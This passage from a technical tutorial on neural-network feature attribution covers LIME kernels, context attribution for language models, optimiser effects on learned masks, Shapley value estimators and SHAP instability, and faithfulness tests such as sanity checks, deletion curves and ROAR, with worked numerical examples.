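The coefficients approach occlusion's (2, 1) as the kernel narrows and those of the equal-weight fit as it widens. With many features, a kernel that is too narrow leaves almost no usable samples. If an image has 50 patches and σ is 1, a sample with 25 patches removed has a weight of about 10⁻¹¹. The few nearly intact samples then determine the coefficients, which vary widely between runs. A kernel that is too wide gives stable coefficients but a poor fit near the input. In a mild case of this, the linear model gives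 1.75 where the network outputs 2.

**Replacement value.** A bad replacement adds evidence of its own, and the usual sign is a confident prediction of a class unrelated to the image. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that the network may classify an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background as a balloon. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a version of occlusion that fills the square with random pixels to reduce this risk. For learned masks, however, Fong and Vedaldi found that noise and constant colours caused more artefacts than blur, because a search can use their sharp contrasts. But a small blurred region may still be recognisable. Repeating the analysis with a second replacement shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice of replacement, though both may create unrealistic inputs.

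### Masking the context of a language model

A language model often answers from supplied material, such as retrieved documents or earlier messages. Context attribution scores each part of that material by how much it contributed to the response. According to *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026), researchers test the scores by removing the top-ranked parts and measuring how much the response's probability falls, or by checking whether the scores predict the effects of other removals.

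ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, closely resembles LIME. It removes random sets of sentences, measures how probable the original response remains and fits a sparse linear model to the results. *Tokengeist* (2026) applies it to conversations between users and AI agents, with 64 masked versions of each conversation. The median conversation has 77 sentences, so the linear model has more coefficients than data points, and many sets of coefficients fit equally well. The sparsity penalty selects a set with few nonzero coefficients, so a coefficient of zero is weak evidence that the model ignored the sentence.

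The paper's main proposal is to trace a response back recursively through earlier turns. This improved ContextCite on every measure for all four models tested, even with so few masked versions.

Removing one passage at a time avoids the linear model but requires a run for every passage. Like occlusion, it can miss relevant passages. If two documents contain the same fact, or the model already learned it in training, removing one document may not change the output. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, from November 2026, studies how few model calls are enough to approximate the effects of removing each passage, under an assumption about the model's stability. Other researchers reduce the work by reusing stored computations, removing groups of passages first or substituting a smaller model.

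Researchers can also train a stand-in model specifically to produce explanations. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) trains one with about 181 million parameters and tests it on two open models and on GPT-4o mini, whose weights are not public. The explanations can only be as accurate as the stand-in's imitation of the original model.

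### The optimiser that fits the mask

Learning a mask by gradient descent requires choosing an optimiser. Fong and Vedaldi used Adam in 2017, while the 2019 work on fixed areas used SGD. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, September 2026) showed that this choice can change what the mask's scores mean.

One method scores a language model's internal components, such as attention heads and neurons, rather than its input. All scores start at zero. At each step, the method draws a random number k of components to keep and turns the scores into a soft mask whose values add up to k. The mask sets how much of each component's own output is kept and how much is replaced by its output on a different prompt. The optimiser adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. Because k varies, the method learns a single ranking, in which the components kept for a small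 k are also kept for any larger k. The method took first place on a public benchmark for locating important components, with a score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up.

At the first step, every mask value equals the same fraction t, the share of components kept. Write eH(t) for how much faster than average the loss falls as component H is restored at that point. Averaged over the random choice of k, the first update is approximately proportional to

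- ∫₀¹ 6t(1 − t) · eH(t) dt with SGD
- P(eH(t) > 0) − P(eH(t) < 0) with Adam, if its ε is very small

The SGD formula is a weighted form of integrated gradients, measured relative to the average component. Adam divides each gradient by a running measure of its size plus a small constant, ε. When ε is tiny, Adam's update depends only on how often a component is better than average, not by how much. Suppose a component is 4 units better than average over the middle quarter of the range of t and 1 unit worse everywhere else. SGD gives it a positive score, proportional to 0.84, while Adam gives it a negative score, proportional to −0.5. A large ε returns Adam to the SGD result.

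The derivation covers only the first step, and the practical effect depended on what the researchers masked. When they masked whole attention heads and layers, Adam and SGD performed about equally well once each had a suitable learning rate. When they masked individual neurons, Adam with its default ε of 10⁻⁸ did worse than SGD, and raising ε to 10⁻² eliminated the difference.

This optimiser is separate from the one that trained the network. The network's weights stay frozen while the mask is fitted, so fitting a mask with Adam does not show what training with Adam does. A comparison of networks trained with SGD and AdamW should use the same mask optimiser for both, because otherwise the mask fitting may cause any difference between the explanations. Identical settings may not be enough, because Adam's behaviour depends on the size of ε relative to the gradients. If one network has much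 larger gradients than the other, the same ε could make Adam behave like SGD on the network with smaller gradients and use only the gradients' signs on the other. Refitting both masks with SGD would show whether this affects the result.

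## Shapley values and how to estimate them

Occlusion counts the interaction between x1 and x2 in the small network twice. The Shapley value avoids this by adding the features one at a time and crediting each with the resulting change in the output. That change depends on which features are already present, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order.

Lloyd Shapley published the idea behind Shapley values in 1953 as a way to share the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Chen, Covert and colleagues give the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. In attribution, the players are the features, and the value function v(S) gives the proceeds for a subset S of them.

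### The formula and the axioms

Write D for the set of all d features. The Shapley value of feature i is

φi = Σ_{S ⊆ D∖{i}} [|S|!·(d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

The Shapley value of feature i is the average change in the output when i is added, taken over all orders in which the features can be added one by one. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order. Of the d! orders, |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! satisfy this, because the features in S can be arranged in |S|! ways and those after i in (d − |S| − 1)! ways.

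For the small network, with a baseline of (0, 0), v is 0 with no features, 1 with x1, 0 with x2 and 2 with both. There are only two orders:

| Order | Change from x1 | Change from x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | 1 | 1 |
| x2, then x1 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The scores (1.5, 0.5) add up to 2. They match LIME's equal-weight fit only because there are two features. With three features, the equal-weight fit gives each of a feature's four possible changes a weight of ¼, while the Shapley weights are ⅓, ⅙, ⅙ and ⅓.

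Shapley proved that, for a fixed value function v, only this formula satisfies four axioms: efficiency, symmetry, dummy and linearity. Efficiency is another name for completeness, and the other three are the axioms from integrated gradients, applied to v instead of the network. Symmetry means that two features get equal scores if they change v equally whichever other features are present, and dummy means that a feature that never changes v gets zero.

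The proof starts from value functions that equal 1 when every feature in some set T is present and 0 otherwise. Dummy gives features outside T a score of 0, symmetry gives those inside T equal scores, and efficiency makes those scores add up to 1, so each is 1/|T|. Every value function is a constant plus a weighted sum of such functions, so by linearity its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores. The small network's value function is the sum of one such function where T contains only x1 and another where T contains both features, so its scores are (1, 0) + (½, ½) = (1.5, 0.5).

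The uniqueness theorem applies to v, not to the network. Sundararajan and Najmi stress that each definition of absence gives a different v with its own Shapley values, so the theorem cannot show which definition is right. Under conditional absence, a column that the network ignores can still change v, so it can receive credit without violating the dummy axiom.

### Why exact values are expensive

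The formula uses v for every subset of the features, which means up to 2^d evaluations. If one evaluation takes a hundredth of a second, 20 features take about three hours and 30 features about four months. Marginal absence multiplies this by the number of background rows, the examples that supply values for absent features.

In a linear model, marginal Shapley values follow directly from the weights and the feature means. For decision trees, TreeSHAP computes exact marginal values without evaluating every subset of features. Neural networks have no such general shortcut, so many of the benchmarks below test estimators on trees, where exact values can be computed, or on networks with few enough features to evaluate every subset.

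### Permutation sampling

The simplest estimate replaces the average over all orders with an average over m random ones:

1. Draw a random order of the features.
2. Start with every feature absent and add them one at a time in that order.
3. Record how much v changes at each step.
4. Repeat with new orders and average each feature's changes.

Each order takes d − 1 new evaluations, because v(∅) and v(D) are the same for every order. The estimate is unbiased, and its scores always satisfy completeness, since the changes along any order add up to v(D) − v(∅).

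In the small network, x1 contributes 1 or 2 with equal chance, so its contribution has a standard deviation of 0.5. The average over m random orders has a standard error of 0.5/√m, which is 0.05 for 100 orders.

Using each order together with its reverse works much better here. The two orders give x1 contributions of 1 and 2, so a single pair averages to the exact answer. The same is true for any value function whose interactions involve at most two features. The feature that comes second is credited with the whole interaction, and reversing the order swaps the two features, so each gets half on average.

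Another variant samples orders separately for each feature. This takes about twice as many evaluations, but allows more samples for features whose contributions vary most. In tests by Chen and colleagues on tree models, KernelSHAP with paired samples converged fastest on datasets with 10 and 79 features, while this kind of adaptive sampling did best with 280 features. They suspected that large datasets contain many features with almost no effect, which need few samples. Their results supported this: when they added 100 useless features to the smallest dataset, the performance of the adaptive methods worsened least.

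### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP estimates all the scores at once with a regression. It looks for numbers β1, …, βd that minimise

Σ_{0<|S|<d} w(|S|) · (v(S) − v(∅) − Σ_{i∈S} βi)²

subject to Σi βi = v(D) − v(∅), where

w(s) = 1 / (C(d, s) · s · (d − s))

and C(d, s) is the number of sets of size s. Very small and nearly complete sets get the largest weights. With ten features, a set of one or nine has a weight of 1/90 and a set of five has a weight of 1/6,300.

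If the sum includes every set, the solution is exactly the Shapley value, however badly a linear model fits v. The proof compares two features at a time. Any two features appear together in sets with the same total weight, and this symmetry makes the solution simple:

βi = d · Σ_{S∋i} w(|S|) · (v(S) − v(∅)) + a constant that is the same for every feature

Subtracting βj from βi removes the constant and every set that contains both features. What remains compares sets that differ only in having i instead of j:

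βi − βj = Σ_{T ⊆ D∖{i,j}} [|T|!·(d − |T| − 2)! / (d − 1)!] · (v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}))

Subtracting the Shapley formula for j from the one for i gives the same expression. The β's and the Shapley values therefore have the same pairwise differences and the same total, so they must be equal.

For the small network, the regression has only two sets to fit, {x1} and {x2}, with equal weights. It minimises (1 − β1)² + (0 − β2)² subject to β1 + β2 = 2, which gives β1 = 1.5 and β2 = 0.5. These are the exact Shapley values, even though the fit misses both points by 0.5.

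In practice KernelSHAP samples sets with probabilities proportional to w and fits the regression to the sampled sets. Every evaluation then contributes to every feature's score. The estimate is consistent, meaning it approaches the true values as the sample grows to include all the sets. *ShaplEIG* (2026) treats consistency as a requirement for any estimator that replaces v with a simpler model.

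### Paired samples

Researchers had long known that KernelSHAP improves greatly if every sampled set comes with its complement, the set of all the other features. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, gave the first general explanation. Writing Sᶜ for the complement of S, any value function splits into two parts:

- odd: (v(S) − v(Sᶜ))/2, which changes sign when S and Sᶜ swap places
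- even: (v(S) + v(Sᶜ))/2, which stays the same

The even part has no effect on Shapley values. Suppose v is purely even and feature i joins the set S in some order. In the reversed order, i joins the complement of S ∪ {i}, and v changes by the opposite amount, so the two changes cancel. Paired sampling makes the regression fit the two parts separately, so the even part doesn't disturb the scores.

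Paired sampling isn't guaranteed to help, because m evaluations then provide only m/2 independent observations. But it did better than unpaired sampling on every dataset that Fumagalli and colleagues tested.

### Leverage SHAP

KernelSHAP's sampling probabilities are a plausible heuristic. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) replaces them with leverage scores, which measure how much each row of a regression can influence the solution. For this regression the leverage score of S is 1/C(d, |S|), so the method can pick a size from 1 to d − 1 with equal probability and then pick a random set of that size. It samples medium-sized sets more often than KernelSHAP does.

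Leverage SHAP also uses pairs and avoids drawing the same set twice. Pairing alone reduced its error by a factor of roughly four or more in every setting of the paper's sample-size experiment.

The method comes with a guarantee. With a number of evaluations of the order of d·log(d/δ) + d/(εδ), the estimate φ̂ satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖φ̂ − φ‖² ≤ ε · γ · ‖φ‖²

Here γ measures how badly the best additive model fits v. The number of evaluations grows only slightly faster than the number of features, but the bound is loose when interactions dominate. The measured error also rose with γ, so this is not only a weakness of the proof.

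On a crime dataset with 101 features and ten evaluations per feature, the mean squared error relative to the size of the true scores was 0.118 for basic KernelSHAP, 0.023 for the optimised version in the SHAP library and 0.014 for Leverage SHAP. Even the best figure corresponds to a typical error of about 12% of the length of the attribution vector. Across the eight datasets, Leverage SHAP's error was about half that of the optimised KernelSHAP.

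### Correcting a simpler model

Linearity allows a further improvement. If g is a simpler function that approximates v, then φ(v) = φ(g) + φ(v − g). Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, compute the first term exactly and estimate the second by sampling, so the sampling error comes only from the difference between v and g. The function g can be a collection of decision trees, which can represent interactions.

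Fitting g and correcting it on the same samples would bias the result, because g looks more accurate on sets it was fitted to. Witter and colleagues avoid this bias by splitting the samples into ten parts, using each part to correct a model fitted to the other nine, and averaging the results. They also prove that a number of evaluations proportional to d is enough to keep the squared error below a chosen fraction of g's weighted squared error.

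With 40 evaluations per feature, the mean relative squared error over eight datasets was 0.00148 for permutation sampling, 0.00088 for KernelSHAP, 0.00046 for Leverage SHAP and 0.00014 for the new method with trees. For the larger datasets, the model being explained was itself a forest of trees, which a tree-based g should approximate well. This doesn't explain the whole advantage, because the method also beat Leverage SHAP by a factor of about 30 on a neural network trained on census data. With very few evaluations, KernelSHAP is more accurate because there is too little data to fit the trees well.

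Fumagalli and colleagues' own estimator, OddSHAP, uses trees only to find important interactions and then fits a regression to the odd part of v. It describes v as a sum of terms β_T·(−1)^{|S∩T|}, one for each set T, and only sets with an odd number of features matter:

φi = −2 · Σ_{T∋i, |T| odd} β_T/|T|

In the small network, β is −0.75 for {x1}, −0.25 for {x2} and 0.25 for both together. The formula does not use the last term and gives (1.5, 0.5) again.

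The following errors are from their benchmark, with about 100 evaluations per feature. The average rank covers eight datasets and eleven estimators, and lower is better throughout:

| Estimator | Language network, 14 features | Image network, 16 features | Trees, 101 features | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.7 | 5.62 |
| Leverage SHAP | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.75 | 3.25 |
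| Regression-adjusted, with trees | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.56 | 2.62 |
| OddSHAP | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.13 | 1.50 |

OddSHAP has the best average rank, but the regression-adjusted method did slightly better on both neural networks. Another estimator in the benchmark assumes that no interaction involves five or more features. It was excellent on most of the tree models but poor on the two networks, where such interactions were common. An estimator's ranking on trees is therefore weak evidence of how well it will do on a network.

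### Choosing the next set from the results so far

*ShaplEIG* uses the values already observed to choose which set to evaluate next, whereas all the estimators since KernelSHAP choose their sets by a rule that ignores those values. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts v for untried sets and estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and evaluates the set expected to most reduce the uncertainty in the Shapley values. This needs fewer evaluations, but choosing the sets could take many hours.

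*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, November 2026) cut that extra time by a factor of 233 to 1,634 with about the same accuracy. It fits only the odd part, chooses sets in pairs and refits the model less often. Over 14 test problems, it had the lowest average error at every budget from 256 to 8,192 evaluations, and it sometimes matched OddSHAP's accuracy with half as many evaluations.

Whether the extra computation saves time overall depends on how slow the network is. OddSHAP reached a given accuracy sooner when each network evaluation took 0.01 seconds, but ShapleyOG was faster when it took 0.1 seconds or more. On a few problems with at most 20 features, other estimators were more accurate, and Rundel and colleagues do not know why.

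### Learned and sparse estimators

Someone who needs explanations for thousands of inputs can train a second network to produce them. FastSHAP trains this explainer by minimising the KernelSHAP regression error over many inputs. The explainer can then compute all the scores for a new input in a single forward pass. A perfectly trained explainer would return exact Shapley values, but real ones are imperfect and, as Chen and colleagues note, vary between training runs. Their scores also need a correction that spreads any missing amount equally over the features to satisfy completeness.

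This is not well suited to comparing optimisers, because each trained network would need its own explainer, and a difference between two explanations could come from how the explainers were trained. Retraining the explainers with different random seeds would show how large that effect is, but would take up much of the time saved by using them.

A 2,000-word document has far too many possible word sets to evaluate them all, and even ten evaluations per word would take 20,000 runs of a language model. SPEX and ProxySPEX, both from 2025, assume that v is sparse, meaning that a few of the β_T terms account for most of it. ProxySPEX fits decision trees to the sampled outputs and extracts the largest terms from the trees. OddSHAP selects its interactions in the same way.

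According to Witter and colleagues, ProxySPEX is more accurate than KernelSHAP up to about five evaluations per feature and less accurate beyond that. ProxySPEX isn't consistent, so its error may not fall to zero even with unlimited evaluations. That may be acceptable for a long prompt, where only a few evaluations per word are practical.

### Sampling error and background variation

Under marginal absence, Shapley estimates can vary with the choice of background rows as well as with the sampled sets, because v(S) is an average over background rows and software usually computes it from a sample of them. Evaluating more sets doesn't reduce the variation that comes from sampling the rows.

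Suppose again that half of the small network's data is (0, 0) and half is (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the only background row, the Shapley values at (1, 1) are (1.5, 0.5). With (1, 1) as the only background row, both values are 0 because the input equals the baseline. The marginal Shapley values are the average of these two results, (0.75, 0.25). If we estimate them from K randomly drawn rows, the score of x1 has a standard error of 0.75/√K, which is 0.075 for 100 rows, even if we evaluate all four sets exactly.

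Whether this counts as an error depends on what the background rows represent. If they are a fixed list that the researcher reports, the scores are exact for that list. If they are a sample standing in for the whole dataset, a different sample would have given different scores, and the explanation should include that uncertainty.

### How much repeated SHAP explanations differ

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much SHAP explanations change between runs of the software. They used four tabular datasets and five types of model, from a single decision tree to the FT-Transformer, a transformer for tabular data. For each input, they explained the same trained model five times, each time with a new background of 100 rows, and compared all ten pairs of explanations. KernelSHAP could evaluate up to 1,024 sets of features. They repeated the comparison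 with the explainer's seed fixed and the training seed varied.

The Euclidean distance between two lists of scores almost never exceeded the study's reference value, which came from randomly generated lists. The rankings were much less stable. These are the results for the FT-Transformer with randomly drawn backgrounds:

| Dataset | Features | Pairs with different top three | Pairs with different top feature |
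|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income | 8 | 24% | – |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

On Give Me Some Credit, the most important feature differed among the five runs for 67.7% of inputs. Some predictions made with high confidence also had unstable explanations.

The paper's opening example is a refused loan applicant for whom two runs shared none of their top three features, although the model's confidence in its prediction was 94%. This is an extreme case, since for the median applicant in the same dataset, three features each ranked in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

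Many of the changes probably involve features with nearly equal scores, where a tiny fluctuation reverses the order. These reversals matter little to someone who reads the scores themselves. But a bank that tells an applicant the three main reasons for a refusal is relying on the ranking, which is the unstable part of the result.

Hwang and colleagues caution that they did not fully separate background variation from the sampling of sets, but their design allows a partial separation. Three of the datasets have at most ten features, so 1,024 evaluations cover every set and only the background can vary. On Give Me Some Credit, increasing the background from 100 to 1,600 rows reduced top-three changes from 49% to 19%. On Diabetes, using all the training data as background reduced them to about zero. German Credit has 65,536 possible sets, and 9–13% of pairs from the two neural models still differed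 there with the full background, presumably because of the choice of sets.

More stable explanations weren't always closer to those from the full data. Summarising the background with k-means clustering, a common shortcut, greatly reduced variation between runs. But for a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89% of these explanations had different top three features from the explanation computed with the full training data, compared with 6% for random backgrounds. Clustering changes the background distribution, so repeated runs give similar estimates of the Shapley values of a different value function.

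The comparison with training seeds matters most for studies of optimisers. Changing the training seed generally altered explanations more than changing the explainer's seed on the two small datasets, but less on the two large ones. With 100 background rows, the explainer's noise could therefore hide a real difference between two training runs. As with random masks, both networks should be explained using the same background rows and feature sets.

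### Choosing a budget and reporting an error bar

The number of network runs equals the number of inputs times the number of feature sets times the number of background rows. Explaining 200 inputs with 1,000 sets and 100 rows takes 20 million runs. One configuration in Hwang and colleagues' study, with 9,000 inputs, took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor.

With ten features or fewer, it makes sense to evaluate every feature set and use the remaining computation for more background rows. With more features, a short pilot can show how much of the variation comes from the sampled sets and how much from the background rows. The pilot repeats the estimate several times for a few inputs, first with a fixed background and new sets, then with fixed sets and new backgrounds. If estimates from m₀ samples have a standard deviation of s across repeats, reducing it to t takes about m₀·(s/t)²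 samples. For x1 in the small network, a single order has a standard deviation of 0.5, so a standard error of 0.01 takes 2,500 orders. This rule suits permutation sampling and background rows. The error of regression-based estimators can fall faster, so their pilot should include two or three sample sizes.

Permutation sampling can also draw a new background row for every order, which samples both sources of variation at once. Each order then needs d + 1 network runs in total, instead of d + 1 for every background row. In the small network with mixed data, x1 contributes 0 half the time, 1 a quarter of the time and 2 a quarter of the time. The average is the correct value, 0.75, and the standard error for 100 orders is 0.083, including the variation from the background.

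In permutation sampling, the standard error of a feature's score can be computed from the same samples, as the standard deviation of the feature's contributions divided by √m. An order and its reverse must count as one observation because their contributions are not independent. KernelSHAP and its successors need another approach. The simplest is to repeat the whole estimate with new samples and average the results. The standard error of that average is the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of repeats. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) proposes two forms of bootstrap, a technique that estimates variation by resampling. ShapleyOG's Gaussian process gives an uncertainty for every score, but this uncertainty is only as reliable as the model's fit to v.

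The completeness gap is a useful check for integrated gradients, but it can't reveal errors in Shapley values estimated by permutation sampling or KernelSHAP. Both methods satisfy completeness by construction, so their scores add up to the correct total even when each score is far from the true Shapley value.

A claim that one feature ranks above another needs an error bar for the difference between their scores. Combining their separate error bars as if the scores were independent is not enough, because the scores have a fixed total, so overestimating one feature means underestimating others. In the small network with a baseline of (0, 0), x1 scores the same as x2 in one order and 2 higher in the other. For 100 random orders, the standard error of the difference is therefore 0.10, whereas treating the two scores as independent would give 0.07. A complete report for x1 would be "1.50 ± 0.05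 (standard error, 100 random orders, baseline (0, 0))", with the difference from x2 given as 1.0 ± 0.1.

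## Testing whether an attribution is faithful

A small error bar shows that an estimate is close to the value its formula defines, but that value may still misrepresent the network. An attribution is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the network's output depends on. Nobody has a list of correct scores for a large network, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly, by changing the network, the input or the method's settings and checking whether the attribution or the output responds as it should.

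### Randomising the weights or the labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared the attribution for an image before and after replacing the network's weights with random ones. The main version of the test replaces the weights layer by layer, from the output to the input. Random weights contain nothing that the network learned, so an attribution that stays the same can't describe what it learned.

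Suppose we randomise the small network's parameters, so that its weights change from 2 and 1 to 0.5 and 1.5 and its bias becomes 0. At (1, 1), gradient times input changes from (2, 1) to (0.5, 1.5), which reverses the ranking of the two inputs. A method that returned the input itself would give (1, 1) both times and fail the test.

Some published methods produce maps that depend little on the network's learned weights. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero as they pass back through each ReLU. Its maps did not change even when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the whole network, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies these maps by Grad-CAM's, failed the same test, while the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed.

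Integrated gradients and gradient times input did better on the weight randomisation test when their scores kept their signs than when only absolute values were compared. In an ImageNet network, the rank correlation between the signed scores before and after randomisation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Absolute values stayed correlated, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised. With a black baseline, black pixels score zero whatever the weights are, and this alone preserves the shape of a white digit on a black background.

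A second version of the test shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it has memorised them, so that it reaches over 95% accuracy on the training images but does no better than chance on new ones. An attribution that stays the same as for a network trained on the true labels can't explain how images relate to labels. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, while guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit. This version requires a full training run, unlike randomising the weights.

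### What the randomisation test can decide

A map can stay the same when a trained network is replaced by a random one, even if the attribution method is sound. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blame the choice of task. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so correct maps for the trained network and the random one may both highlight it. They built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided backpropagation passed this test, as did the plain gradient, because it highlighted the relevant object for each trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random one.

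Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to how the test scores and randomises. Researchers often measure the similarity of two maps with SSIM, an index that compares local brightness, contrast and structure. Two maps of independent random noise score close to the minimum, so a method that outputs noise gets a nearly perfect result. Gradient maps are noisy, which gives them an advantage unrelated to faithfulness.

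Randomising from the top also leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful attribution should score it near zero before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues prove that when two equally large groups of activations feed one unit and one group is at least ten times as strong, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of making the larger positive contribution under random weights. In a ResNet-34, whose skip connections carry signals around each block of layers, randomising one layer left the logits clearly correlated with the originals. A faithful attribution for such a network should therefore change only partly.

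They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation has any effect on an attribution, but cannot rank the methods that pass. They also covered the highest-scoring regions with blurred patches and measured the fall in the output. On this measure, guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test instead. One version averages the attributions over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing them, which removes some of the advantage of noisy methods. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, a modest change. The other version drops the comparison of maps and measures how much more disordered the map becomes when all the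 weights are random:

q = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

Here e is the original map, ê is the map from the random network and ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the scores. If 90% of the original scores fall in one bin and 10% in another, the entropy is 0.33. If the scores from the random network are split evenly between the two bins, the entropy is 0.69, so q is about 1.1. When the original map is already noisy, its entropy can't rise much. None of the ten methods did best on every task, and none produced maps that became as disordered as purely random scores.

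It seems right to read the test as yes-or-no, though researchers don't always do so. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges the criticism and uses the test only as a complementary diagnostic, but still treats the variant with the lowest similarity as the best. Even a yes-or-no result is of limited use for comparing optimisers, because a trained network differs greatly from a random one, and a method that distinguishes them may still miss the difference between two trained networks.

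### Deletion and insertion curves

Deletion tests the scores against the network's own behaviour. The user replaces features with baseline values, starting with the highest score, and plots the output after each replacement. A faithful ranking should make the output fall quickly, so a small area under the curve is good. Insertion starts from the baseline, often a blurred image, and adds features in the same order, so a large area is good. On the small network, with a baseline of (0, 0) and half the width of the plot for each feature, the results are:

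| Highest-ranked feature | Deletion outputs | Area | Insertion outputs | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0, 1, 2 | 1 |
| x2 | 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 2 | 0.5 |

Both tests give a better result when x1 is ranked first. They don't distinguish (2, 1) from (4/3, 2/3) or (1.5, 0.5), because only the order of the scores affects the curves. A related measure, usually called fidelity, also uses the size of the scores. It removes many random sets of features and correlates the fall in the output with the sum of the removed features' scores.

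The area under a deletion or insertion curve means little without a control. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) compares each curve with one produced by ordering the features at random. On 30 series drawn at random from 174,685, the attribution ordering did better on both tests. Over five choices of background data, the average gap was 0.216 to 0.263 for deletion and 0.269 to 0.284 for insertion, with p-values below 0.005 throughout. A method with a gap near zero would be of no use for ranking features, though beating a random order is only a minimal requirement.

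The main objection is that the network wasn't trained on masked inputs, so its output may collapse simply because the image is unfamiliar. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and a network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A network trained on images masked in this way reached 63.53%, so the masked images still contained most of the information needed for classification, but the original network couldn't use it.

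A random-order control partly addresses this problem, since both curves use masked images. But the masks differ in shape, and scattered holes may disturb a network more or less than one solid block. Binder and colleagues use blurred patches to keep the colours natural, which reduces the problem but removes less information. The choice of replacement can change which method ranks first, as the earlier results on baselines showed, so a result is more reliable if it holds for two replacements.

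### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' answer was ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

1. Compute the attribution for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels, say 10% or 50% of each image, with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images.

The retrained networks have learned from masked images, so a fall in accuracy should come from lost information. A method fails if masking the pixels it ranks highest lowers accuracy no faster than masking random pixels. The gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad all failed on three image datasets. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random masking. One squares the gradients before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance. The study covered 18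 methods and trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets. That much training is a good reason why few users run the test on their own problem.

Retraining produces a different network from the one being explained. If f = x1 and x2 is a copy of x1, the attribution (1, 0) is correct for the original network. After x1 is removed, the retrained network can use x2 instead, so its accuracy doesn't fall. An attribution that wrongly ranked x2 first would score equally well. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features are a problem and suggest removing different fractions of the features, since accuracy should drop sharply once a whole redundant group is gone. That reveals the redundancy, but not which copy the original network used. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) makes the related point that ROAR concerns which variables matter to a model's accuracy,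 rather than the single prediction that an attribution explains.

Hooker and colleagues' demonstration shows the same shift from model to data. They generated 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label, and fitted a linear model. Deleting the 12 uninformative features first quickly reduced the model's accuracy, but with retraining, accuracy did not fall until they began deleting the informative ones. All 16 features contain the same noise in different amounts, and the best linear fit uses the 12 uninformative features to subtract noise from the other four, so deleting them damages this model. Statisticians call such features suppressors because they carry no information about the label by themselves but still affect the model's output. Deletion without retraining therefore correctly measured the model's dependence on these features, although Hooker and colleagues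 took the result as proof that the method misleads. ROAR correctly measured how well the label can be predicted from the data without them.

Another problem is that blurred maps score better under ROAR. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) smoothed attribution maps with a standard filter that uses neither the network nor the image. Such a filter cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved results in 78 of 81 comparisons under ROAD, a variant meant to reduce confounding.

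Neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so erasing a solid block removes more information than erasing the same number of scattered pixels. When 90% of each bird photograph was erased at random, retrained networks reached 61.95% accuracy if the erased pixels were scattered and 5.33% if they formed one rectangle. Across attribution methods, the smoothness of the maps accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy. This casts some doubt on the success of the squared and variance methods, because Hooker and colleagues noticed that these methods tended to remove whole objects.

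Song and colleagues recommend keeping ROAR but reporting the smoothness of the maps beside the scores. A random block of the same size would be a useful extra control. Even with these additions, ROAR is a poor choice for comparing optimisers, because it replaces the networks being compared with retrained ones.

### Planting a feature with a known role
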